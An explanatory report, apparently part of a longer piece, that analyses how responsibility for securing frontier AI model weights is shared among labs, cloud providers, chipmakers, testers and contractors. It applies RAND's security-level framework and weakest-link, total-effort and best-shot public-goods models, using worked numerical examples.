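# Weakest-link problems in protecting frontier AI model weights across labs, cloud providers and contractors

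## Model weights, who can reach them, and how their protection is graded

A weakest-link problem arises when several parties guard something together and the least careful of them determines how safe it is. Protecting frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, is partly a problem of this kind. The companies that train these models (frontier labs) rent computers from cloud providers, buy chips from manufacturers, run other people's software and hire contractors and testers. An attacker can try to steal a model through any of these organisations, and each decides for itself how much to spend on security. Economists have a well-developed theory of shared protection, but they wrote almost none of it with AI in mind.

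### What weights are and why a theft is permanent

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are what a thief would want to steal. When a language model answers a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. Training gradually adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. Weights are ordinary computer data, but they take up a lot of space. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that labs and policy writers still use as a yardstick, RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow.

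A copy of the weights is therefore as good as the original, and the lab still has its own copy after a theft. The thief also avoids nearly all of the expense of training the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments).

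A lab cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It can't disable them as it would a leaked password, and the thief can share any number of copies. Monitoring and usage limits run on the lab's own servers, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. Labs also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that whoever has the weights can remove that training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The stolen model will keep its abilities even after newer models overtake it.

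### From training to customer use

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public use through an API (an interface that customers send requests to over the internet), and on-premises use, where another organisation runs the model itself. Each environment puts the weights within reach of different outsiders.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, in a data centre that the lab may own or rent. The training software regularly saves checkpoints, interim copies that let the run resume after a fault. RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the copies that a security team may have forgotten or never known about. The same machines also run software libraries maintained by people outside the lab. Attackers once slipped a malicious package into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a library that much of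 the industry uses to build models, and extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. Hardware can also expose data. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics chips that let a malicious program read memory belonging to other programs on the same machine, possibly including weights. Data contractors, who write and label examples for the model to learn from, also work around this stage, though they don't need access to the weights.

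After training, researchers adjust the model and experiment on it. Thiergart said in 2025 that some still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected labs to cut back. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

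Outside firms test the model for dangerous abilities before and after release. Anthropic works with a security firm called Irregular to test hacking ability, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Labs may share such a firm. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) traces incidents at three labs to a single vendor.

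A lab that releases a model to the public must copy the weights onto many servers to answer many customers. Running those servers can also involve more companies than a customer realises. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 businesses, kept its development machines with an outside cloud provider. Intruders attacked that provider in October 2026 and got from there into Fireworks's machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

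Only some of the organisations along this path are holders of the weights, meaning they store a usable copy or have enough access to make one. The others have an interface, some data or credentials, or they make a component that a holder relies on. RAND does not sort organisations this way; the table's categories are inferred from the environments and attack methods RAND describes.

| Party | Stage | What it ordinarily has | Holder? |
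|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff with direct access | All | The weights | Yes |
| Cloud provider or data-centre operator | Training, research, public use | The machines that store and run the weights | Yes, if its administrators can read storage or memory |
| Organisation running the model on its own premises | On-premises use | The weights | Yes |
| Chip and server makers | All | The design of the hardware and its built-in software | No, but a flaw or hidden backdoor can expose the weights |
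| Software-library maintainers | All | Control over code that runs beside the weights | No, but a malicious update can expose the weights |
| Data contractors | Training | Training data, sometimes credentials | No, unless the credentials lead to the weights |
| Outside testers | Before and after release | Usually an interface | Usually no |
| API customers | Public use | An interface | No |

A change of technology can move a party from one group to the other. With confidential computing, a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on them, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. If that works as intended, a cloud provider can run a model without being able to copy it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production. Credentials can have the opposite effect, because a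 contractor whose password mistakenly opens a storage account containing the weights is a holder, even if neither the contractor nor the lab has noticed.

### Attack vectors, attackers and Security Levels

Five researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular. Irregular is thus now a supplier of the kind the framework covers. The authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and searched for real cases of each attack method they considered.

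They arrived at 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for instance by finding a less secure copy;
- attacks specific to AI;
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, such as by wiretap;
- unauthorised physical access, up to and including military takeover;
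- supply chain attacks;
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

Attacks through suppliers have their own category, with separate entries for the services and equipment an organisation uses, the outside code in its software, and vendors with access to its information. But most of the other vectors do not depend on who the victim is. For example, a thief can bribe an engineer at a cloud provider as well as one at a lab.

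The framework ranks attackers by operational capacity on a five-step scale, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each step includes all the abilities of those below it. For each attack vector at each step, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only ubiquitous protections. The scores are rough averages of their opinions. Eight vectors were rated probably infeasible for the three weaker groups but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a lab could reasonably ignore them only if it was planning for criminals and not for states.

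Security Levels 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5) correspond to the five attacker capacities, and a system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching capacity. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim this. RAND lists many measures for each level, including all those required at lower levels. For each level, the table gives one measure that concerns the weights or access to them and one that concerns suppliers.

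| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure for the weights | A measure for suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Control and log access to sensitive assets | Check the reputation of software before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Keep weights on servers only, never on local devices | Review the security of vendors |
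| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Let authorised users reach weights only through software that hinders copying | Hold the supply chain to a standard commensurate with the organisation's own |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave | Use only software that meets a set standard for secure building and delivery |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside production use, keep weights on a completely isolated network | Make hardware and software in-house or buy from an extremely reliable source |

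A lab whose researchers keep weights on laptops, as Thiergart described in 2025, fails even SL2, near the bottom of the scale, for that reason alone. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be reached and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make it an option for US labs. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3.

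The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The SL4 list is therefore a compromise among experts, and nobody has shown that a lab that meets it would keep out the attackers it names.

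Parts of the framework are also dated. It assumes that the size of the weights makes theft easier to notice or prevent, which is the reason for limiting outgoing data. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days to transfer out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) weakens that assumption by showing that a thief can compress weights much further than a lab would for ordinary use.

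A more basic limit is that a Security Level describes a system, and RAND wrote its recommendations for AI organisations to carry out themselves. The same weights may be held at one level in a lab's well-guarded cluster and at another on a customer's premises. RAND acknowledges that however well the main copy is protected, the weights can still be stolen if a less secure copy exists. It also says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but developers have adopted them as a reference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one company's promise to adopt measures "based on recommendations in RAND's" study once its models reach certain dangerous abilities.

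### The public record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true of frontier labs in early December 2026, but it is no longer clearly true of the companies around them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks confirmed one of its October breaches affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. A Chinese-language summary of the company's notice, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Neither source links them to a frontier lab.

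RAND, writing earlier, knew of one clear case and one debatable case in which a leading model leaked and could not be recovered. Its examples are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French lab Mistral in January 2024. The two findings are compatible if theft means a break-in. Meta had supplied LLaMA to approved researchers, and an employee of a customer with early access leaked the Mistral model. Both models apparently leaked through outsiders who had received them legitimately, so these older cases are relevant to how many organisations should hold a copy.

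Some widely reported incidents belong in neither group. US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The firms allegedly used distillation, which means putting many questions to a model through its interface and training another model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because it counts mimicry as a threat alongside copying, but the imitator ends up with different weights and usually a weaker model. In a separate case of unauthorised use, a small online group reportedly gained access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected testers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). The group could run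 the model, but Anthropic could still cut off its access.

The near-absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and a state that had copied a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen weights, because they would probably reveal the theft by trying to sell the weights or demand a ransom.

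### Public goods and free riding

Whether the organisations on this path will protect weights well enough depends partly on who pays for protection and who benefits. Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Street lighting is an example. Suppose four households share a dark lane with room for four lamps. Each lamp costs its buyer £100, and lighting its stretch of the lane is worth £40 to each household.

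A household that buys a lamp pays £100 for £40 worth of light, so it does better not to buy, whatever its neighbours do. All four households reason the same way, and the lane stays dark. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. It is a poor outcome because each lamp would be worth £160 to the four households together. If every household bought one, each would pay £100 for £160 worth of light and come out £60 ahead. Four lamps are the social optimum, which means they make total benefit minus total cost as large as possible, at £240 for the lane compared with zero if nobody buys. But the arrangement is fragile without an agreement to hold it in place, because a household that drops out saves £100 and loses only £40 worth of light. It still enjoys the light from its neighbours' three lamps without paying for one, which economists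 call free riding.

RAND does not use this vocabulary, and applying it to weights is an inference. A data contractor that tightens its access controls pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to the lab, the lab's other suppliers and members of the public whom a stolen model could harm. The contractor therefore has reason to do less than would be best for all of them together. The comparison with the lane is imperfect because a lamp there is worth £40 to each household however many the neighbours have bought, while a contractor's better controls may be worth nothing if an attacker can copy the same weights from a badly run cloud account.

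## Weakest link, total effort and best shot: how separate efforts combine

Lighting the lane and protecting weights differ in how separate efforts combine. Economists use the term "aggregation technology" for the rule that turns several parties' efforts into one level of security. Under total effort, security depends on the sum of all efforts. Under weakest link, it equals the lowest effort anyone makes, and under best shot, it equals the highest.

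### Dykes and city walls

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared these rules in 1983 and illustrated weakest link with an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander can build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke. Brooks imagines two inhabitants, one more nervous than the other. The nervous one would like a high dyke but, on learning how low the neighbour plans to build, settles for the same height, because a higher dyke would cost more money without keeping out any more water.

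In his 2002 paper *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the three rules to computer security and explained them with city walls. If a city has one wall and its strength depends on all the work the builders put in, the rule is total effort. If the wall's height varies and attackers climb over the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best shot.

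*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives examples from computing. When many machines jointly send out a file, an attacker who wants to slow the transfer faces their total effort. A single weak password that lets an intruder into an organisation's network is a weakest link. A censor who wants to remove a document from the internet faces a best-shot defence, because one surviving machine keeps the document available. The extra copies that protect a document from censorship would make a lab's weights harder to keep secret.

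Here, these terms always refer to the defenders. *Best shot* can also describe an attacker. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an attacker who needs only one vulnerability has a best-shot objective, while the defender of the same system has a weakest-link one.

### Varian's model

Each party *i* in Varian's model chooses an effort xᵢ and pays cᵢ for every unit of it. The function F combines the efforts, and is either their sum, their minimum or their maximum. P(F) is the probability that the system stays secure, and vᵢ is what party *i* gains if it does. The party's expected payoff is

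P(F(x)) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Varian assumes that P is increasing and concave, so more effort always helps, but each additional unit helps less than the one before. In the basic version, two parties choose their effort at the same time, and no attacker responds to them. Varian then considers parties who move first, adversaries, fines and negligence rules.

Suppose a lab gains 20 if its weights stay safe and a supplier gains 2, perhaps in millions of dollars, and each pays 1 per unit of effort. These numbers are invented, and Varian did not write about weights. The chance that the weights stay safe is P = 1 − e^(−F), where F is the combined effort, so theft is certain when F is zero. One unit of combined effort gives a 63% chance of staying secure, two units 86% and three units 95%. Each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

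A party working alone would add effort until the cost of a little more equaled its benefit, which happens when v × e^(−x) = c. Solving for x gives x = ln(v/c), where ln is the natural logarithm and v/c is the party's benefit-cost ratio. That ratio is 20 for the lab and 2 for the supplier, so the lab's preferred level of effort is ln 20, or 3.00, and the supplier's is ln 2, or 0.69.

### Total effort: the lab does everything

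If the two efforts add up, the lab wants the total to reach 3.00 and doesn't mind who provides it. Suppose the supplier starts with 0.69 and the lab adds 2.31. The total is now far above what the supplier would pay for, so the supplier cuts back and the lab makes up the difference, until the lab is making all 3.00 units of effort and the supplier none. At that point, a little more effort would bring the supplier only 0.10 per unit and cost it 1 per unit. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and P is 0.95.

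Varian's Fact 1 is the general result that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio sets the level of security and all the others free ride. The parties can share the work only if their ratios are exactly equal. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) describes a related result for networks in which each party benefits from the efforts of only some of the others. When costs are linear, these networks always have an equilibrium in which some parties make their full effort and the rest free ride.

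The social optimum counts both parties' gains, so effort should continue until 22 × e^(−F) = 1, which gives a total of 3.09 and a P of 0.955. The supplier free rides completely, but this does almost no damage. The lab and supplier's combined payoff is 17.904 in equilibrium and 17.909 at the optimum. The difference is small because the lab already receives 20 of the 22 units of benefit, so it ignores very little of the total when it decides for itself.

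Free riding does more harm when the less efficient party does the work. Suppose the supplier can provide a unit of effort for 0.5 instead of 1. Its benefit-cost ratio is now 4, still well below the lab's 20, so the lab continues to do everything. But the combined payoff would be highest if the supplier did it all, with an effort of 3.78 and a P of 0.977. The payoff would then rise from 17.9 to 19.6. Under total effort, equilibrium effort is always too low, and sometimes the more expensive party makes it (Varian's Fact 3).

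*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models something close to total effort in an AI supply chain. An AI provider trains its model to behave safely, and competing firms that build on it can add safety training of their own. The two investments add up, although the provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to each firm's business. The firms pay the provider a negotiated fee, but this does not fully reward the provider for the benefit its training brings them, so the provider may invest too little. Payment between companies can evidently reduce this kind of problem without removing it. However, Tsoy is concerned with smaller errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and the model does not establish that protecting weights follows the same rule.

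### Weakest link: any level from zero to the supplier's limit

If security equals the lower of the two efforts, each party will match the other's effort up to its own preferred level. When the supplier makes an effort of 0.4, the lab also makes 0.4, because more would add no security. The supplier has no reason to drop below 0.4, since a unit of effort at that level still gives it security worth 1.34 and costs 1. So 0.4 each is an equilibrium.

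By the same reasoning, every equal pair of efforts from zero to 0.69 is an equilibrium. Zero is included because a party whose partner does nothing gains nothing from its own effort. There are no equilibria above 0.69, since the supplier would cut back whatever the lab did. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that for any number of parties, the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest of the parties' preferred levels.

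Both parties are better off at 0.69 than at any lower equilibrium. Varian regards this best equilibrium as the likely outcome, though Cornes and Hartley point out that experiments have not supported this assumption. Even at the best equilibrium, P is only 0.50. Under weakest link, the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines security (Varian's Fact 2), so raising the lab's ratio from 20 to 200 would not change the result.

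At the social optimum both parties make the same effort, so each additional unit of security costs 2 instead of 1. Setting 22 × e^(−x) = 2 gives an effort of ln 11, or 2.40, each and a P of 0.91. This is lower than the 0.955 under total effort because every improvement requires more effort from both parties, which is Varian's Fact 4. The gap between equilibrium and optimum is now large, with a combined payoff of 9.6 in equilibrium and 15.2 at the optimum.

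### Why the weakest-link shortfall is not free riding

The supplier is not free riding under weakest link. Its effort is 0.69, the same as the lab's, and it gets no more protection than its own effort supports. A free rider makes little effort because others are making a lot, and would do more if they stopped. That describes the supplier well under total effort, where it would raise its effort from zero to 0.69 if the lab gave up. Under weakest link, it would cut its effort if the lab did.

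The lab also can't make up for the supplier's low effort by raising its own. If it went from 0.69 to its preferred 3.00, it would spend another 2.30 and P would stay at 0.50. The supplier prefers less effort because it has less to lose from a theft. Raising both efforts to the optimum of 2.40 would increase the lab's payoff from 9.3 to 15.8, but the supplier would go from a gain of 0.31 to a loss of 0.58.

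Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a diagram in his original paper, shows where this conflict lies. Between the two parties' preferred levels, 0.69 and 3.00 in the example, one party can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient level is in that interval. Below the interval, both parties gain by moving up together, so a low equilibrium is a coordination failure that they could escape if each trusted the other to act. Trust doesn't help within the interval, where the supplier will choose 2.40 only if somebody changes its costs or its stake enough to raise its benefit-cost ratio from 2 to 11.

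How the benefit is divided matters a great deal. If the lab and the supplier each gained 11 from keeping the weights safe, the total would still be 22, and the optimum would not change under either rule.

| Rule | Gains of lab and supplier | Equilibrium effort | P in equilibrium | Optimal effort | P at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 20 and 2 | 3.00 in total | 0.95 | 3.09 in total | 0.955 |
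| Total effort | 11 and 11 | 2.40 in total | 0.91 | 3.09 in total | 0.955 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 20 and 2 | 0.69 each | 0.50 | 2.40 each | 0.91 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 11 and 11 | 2.40 each | 0.91 | 2.40 each | 0.91 |

Dividing the benefit equally removes the weakest-link shortfall. Each party pays half the cost of an improvement and receives half the benefit, so it makes the same choice for itself that it would make for both. Under total effort, an equal division makes the shortfall worse, because whoever does the work now ignores half the benefit instead of a small part.

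Strictly, only the ratios of stake to unit cost need to be equal. A supplier with a stake of only 2 would match the lab's effort of 3.00 if a unit of effort cost it 0.1, because its ratio would also be 20. So a small company with little at stake is not necessarily a weak link, because it may be able to protect the weights cheaply, for instance by deleting its copy when a project ends.

Brooks has a different objection, that Anarchia is a poor example of the theory it is meant to illustrate. The nervous islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side facing the neighbour. If the island is square and each inhabitant owns half, this takes three lengths of dyke instead of two. Each unit of height then costs the islander half as much again, but they no longer depend on the neighbour.

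The objection also applies to the lab's case. If the lab could protect itself independently at a cost of 1.5 per unit of effort, it would choose an effort of 2.59 and reach a P of 0.925. Its payoff would be 14.6, compared with 9.3 when it depends on the supplier. Even at four times the normal cost, its payoff would be slightly higher than 9.3. The P of 0.50 therefore applies only where the lab cannot protect itself independently, or where doing so is very expensive. Confidential computing would provide this kind of protection against a cloud provider, if it worked as intended.

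### What happens as parties are added

A frontier lab has many different suppliers. Varian's Fact 5 covers parties that value security equally but have different costs of providing it. Under total effort, the party with the lowest cost determines security, and a larger group is more likely to include a party with a very low cost. Under weakest link, the party with the highest cost determines security, so security tends to fall as the group grows. The optimal level under weakest link depends on the average cost, which doesn't tend to rise as the group grows, so adding parties usually widens the gap between actual and optimal security.

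Adding a second supplier to the example, with a stake of 1.5, leaves P at 0.95 under total effort. Under weakest link, it lowers effort in the best equilibrium to 0.41 and P to 0.33. A contractor with a stake below 1 would make no effort, because even the first bit would cost more than it brought in, and P would fall to zero. Brooks describes the same problem on Anarchia, where defending any of the coast is pointless if one islander thinks no dyke of any height is worth its cost. If one supplier in ten had a stake below 1, a lab that picked 20 at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

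All this depends on the parties being different. When they are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is optimal however many parties there are (Varian's Fact 7). In that equilibrium, ten parties with stakes of 20 and costs of 1 would each choose 3.00, the optimal level. Under total effort, the ten would still produce only 3.00 between them, although the optimal total would have risen to 5.30 (Fact 6).

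Cornes and Hartley give a reason to be wary of Fact 7 in large groups. They consider rules close to weakest link, in which low efforts matter much more than high ones but high ones still count a little. Under their assumptions, such a rule has a single equilibrium. As the rule gets closer to pure weakest link, this equilibrium approaches a level below the best one, and that level falls as the number of parties grows. With their method and Varian's payoffs, each of ten parties behaves as if a unit of effort raised security by only a tenth of a unit. With stakes of 20, they would settle at 0.69 instead of 3.00. This theoretical argument about which equilibrium to expect does not show that real groups end up there.

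Grossklags and colleagues disagree with Varian about total effort. In their model, adding players makes protection less likely. The disagreement comes entirely from their dividing the sum of efforts by the number of players. In a network of 100, each player's effort then counts for a hundredth as much, so nobody protects unless their expected loss is more than 100 times the cost of protecting. Varian's builders all work on one wall, whose length doesn't change when another builder arrives, whereas each player in Grossklags's model brings a machine that also needs protecting. A lab's new suppliers usually bring new systems, so even where efforts add up, Varian's optimism about larger groups may not carry over to protecting weights.

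### Is best shot really the same as total effort?

Varian covers best shot in a few lines. He calls it equivalent to total effort and says that obviously only the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. He is right about the lab and the supplier. If the supplier made its preferred effort of 0.69, the lab would receive 10 by accepting a P of 0.50, or 16.0 by making an effort of 3.00 itself. The lab would make the effort, and the supplier would then stop.

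But suppose the supplier's stake is 15. Working alone, it would choose an effort of 2.71, which makes P 0.933. The lab then receives 18.7 without any effort of its own, so it has no reason to take over and receive 16.0. The supplier has no reason to stop, since nobody else is protecting the weights. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which the lab does everything and one in which the supplier does.

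Under total effort, the supplier could not end up doing all the work, because the lab would want slightly more security and could add the missing 0.29 units, after which the supplier would begin to cut back. Under best shot, an extra 0.29 units from the lab achieves nothing, and the lab has to provide all 3.00 units itself to improve on the supplier's effort. With these payoffs, the second equilibrium appears once the supplier's stake reaches 20/(1 + ln 20), or about 5.0, which is a quarter of the lab's.

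Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that a best-shot game has one equilibrium for each party whose preferred level is high enough that all the others would rather accept it than replace it. In their example, two players have the same tastes but different incomes, and either can end up doing all the work as long as neither income is more than double the other. Varian's claim therefore holds when one party cares far more about security than everyone else, and fails when several have similar ratios. The theory does not determine which of those will act, and each may wait for another.

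Grossklags and colleagues go further and say that when the players are identical, best shot has no equilibrium in which anyone protects. They reason that if everyone free rides, each player wants to protect, and if everyone protects, each wants to stop. This rules out only equilibria in which all players do the same thing. If protection is worth its cost and cheaper than insurance, one player can protect while the others do nothing, and none would gain by changing. The failure they describe is still plausible among parties who have not agreed who is responsible. They suggest that side payments could solve the problem in small groups.

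Experiments support the broad pattern. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants choose in sequence and found, as theory predicted, the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But low free riding under weakest link does not ensure good protection. In the lab-and-supplier example, nobody free rides under that rule, and thieves still succeed half the time.

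### Mixtures of the three rules

Many real systems mix the rules, as Varian acknowledges. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers exchanging data. An attacker first targets the less secure computer, so the weakest-link rule applies. Once both computers are well protected, the attacker may turn to the routes between them, and because there are several routes, the best-shot rule then applies.

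Hirshleifer describes a family of rules between weakest link and total effort, in which every effort counts but higher efforts may count for less than lower ones. With two parties, security is the lower effort plus some fraction of the higher one. The rule is weakest link when that fraction is zero and total effort when it is one.

Free riding returns surprisingly early along this scale. Suppose the higher effort counts for a quarter. The lab can now raise security by itself, though it needs four units of effort for each unit of security. It chooses an effort of 6.4, which produces 1.6 units of security and a P of 0.80. That is more security than the supplier would ever work to get, so the supplier stops making any effort. The same thing happens whenever the higher effort counts for more than a tenth, the supplier's stake divided by the lab's. Compared with pure weakest link, the lab's payoff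 rises only from 9.3 to 9.6, because it puts so much effort into making up for the supplier. The supplier's payoff rises from 0.31 to 1.60.

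## Which parts of weight protection are weakest-link and which are not

Computer security professionals often say that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, applied the saying to AI in a brief on cloud security, describing model weights and other valuable data as "only as secure as the weakest component of their infrastructure". That is true of only some protections for weights.

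In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman objects that engineers build secure systems with redundancy, not as chains, just as they build planes that can land after losing an engine. An intruder who slips past a company's firewall still has to avoid the software that watches the network and the antivirus program on each computer. Hoepman would rather compare security to a wall that attackers shoot at, where each broken defence leaves a hole but few holes are big enough to crawl through.

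The objection holds for layers of defence around one copy of the weights, but not for complete copies at different organisations, which none of Hoepman's examples involve. If two houses contain copies of the same secret document, the alarm in one does not stop a burglar from breaking into the other. One of his examples also depends on a remedy that labs lack. When an electronic payment card is cloned, the issuer can spot the clone in its transaction records and block the card, which limits the damage. A lab can't block a stolen copy of its weights, so records of suspicious activity help only if somebody acts on them before the thief has the whole file.

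### Copies and layers

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, but has to defeat every layer protecting it. How these defences combine also depends on why attacks succeed. Suppose skill alone decides, so that anyone who can beat a strong defence can also beat every weaker one. If several organisations hold copies, protection is then pure weakest link, because a thief only has to be good enough to beat the worst-protected one. If several layers surround a single copy, protection is pure best shot, because the thief has to be good enough to beat the strongest layer and the others add nothing.

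Now suppose luck decides whether each layer fails, independently of the others. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time then fail together only 1% of the time. If a layer with effort x fails with probability e^(−x), as in the lab-and-supplier example, two layers both fail with probability e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂)). Only the sum of the efforts matters, so the rule is total effort. This reasoning is an inference from the definitions. Real attackers need both skill and luck, so layers tend to be somewhere between best shot and total effort.

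Most attacks on a lab involve both structures. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July, that different attack methods can each lead to a breach, but a real campaign typically chains several together. In a May 2025 account of its security, Anthropic listed four ways for an attacker to get in: through employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks or cloud services. These are alternatives, but the next two steps, gaining wider access and then getting the data out, are layers that every intruder has to pass.

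Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose an attacker tries all four entrances and has a 20% chance of getting in through each. Once inside, the attacker has a 30% chance of gaining wider access and then a 10% chance of getting the weights out. At least one entrance works 59% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 1.8% of the time. Sealing one entrance would lower the attack's success rate to 1.5%, while halving the chance of getting the weights out would lower it to 0.9%.

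A lab can also make employee accounts less of a weakest link by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, as Anthropic does for any employee who needs it. One compromised account is then less likely to expose the weights. Suppose 50 employees have access, and attackers have an independent 1% chance of taking over each account in a year. They would have a 39% chance of taking over at least one account that year, but only a 9% chance of taking over two or more. The second approval helps less if the approver accepts false requests that look plausible.

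The table sorts the main protections by what a thief has to defeat. The classification is inferred from the definitions and from the attacks that RAND and Anthropic describe.

| Protection | What a thief has to defeat | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies at different holders | Any one holder | Weakest link |
| Entrances to one lab's network | Any one entrance | Weakest link |
| Layers around one copy | Every layer | Best shot or total effort |
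| Approval by a second employee | Any two accounts | Between weakest link and total effort |
| A chip or software library that every holder uses | One component | None of the three, because it is a single point of failure |
| Knowledge of how to build the model | Any person or document that contains it | Weakest link, with far more holders |

### The chance of at least one theft

Labs rarely publish how many organisations hold their weights. Customers can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic ships the weights to many data centres belonging to all three cloud providers. Its evidence is indirect, since it relies on the wide range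 of regions where Amazon offers Claude.

Pure weakest link would put the risk for all these copies at the level of the worst-protected one. That is too optimistic, because a thief who fails there may succeed somewhere else. Let pᵢ be the chance that someone steals the weights from holder *i* within a year. If the holders' risks are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is the product of the separate chances, and the chance of at least one theft is

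1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the holders. A single theft is the right thing to count, since the thief can then make any number of copies.

If ten organisations hold the weights and each has a 2% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 18%. If one of them becomes careless and its risk rises to 20%, the total rises to 33%. Adding ten more organisations at 2% each would have raised the total by about the same amount.

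But the careful holders still matter. Halving the weak holder's risk lowers the total from 33% to 25%, while halving the risk at each of the other nine lowers it to 27%. If the total depended only on the weakest holder, improving the other nine would achieve nothing. The weak holder is still the better place to start, because nine organisations have to act to nearly match what one can do. If a unit of effort removes 63% of the remaining risk at the holder where it is spent, as in the lab-and-supplier example, it would cut the total by 10.5 percentage points at the weak holder, compared with 0.9 at any one of the others.

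The independence assumption is questionable. If one cloud provider runs ten data centres with the same administrators and software, an intruder who can enter one can perhaps enter all of them. In the extreme case, where a breach of one site always means a breach of all ten, the chance of a theft is 2% instead of 18%. The intruder would get ten copies instead of one, but the other nine would be of no extra use. The number of separately run organisations is therefore a better guide to the risk than the number of buildings.

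### Cornes's weaker link

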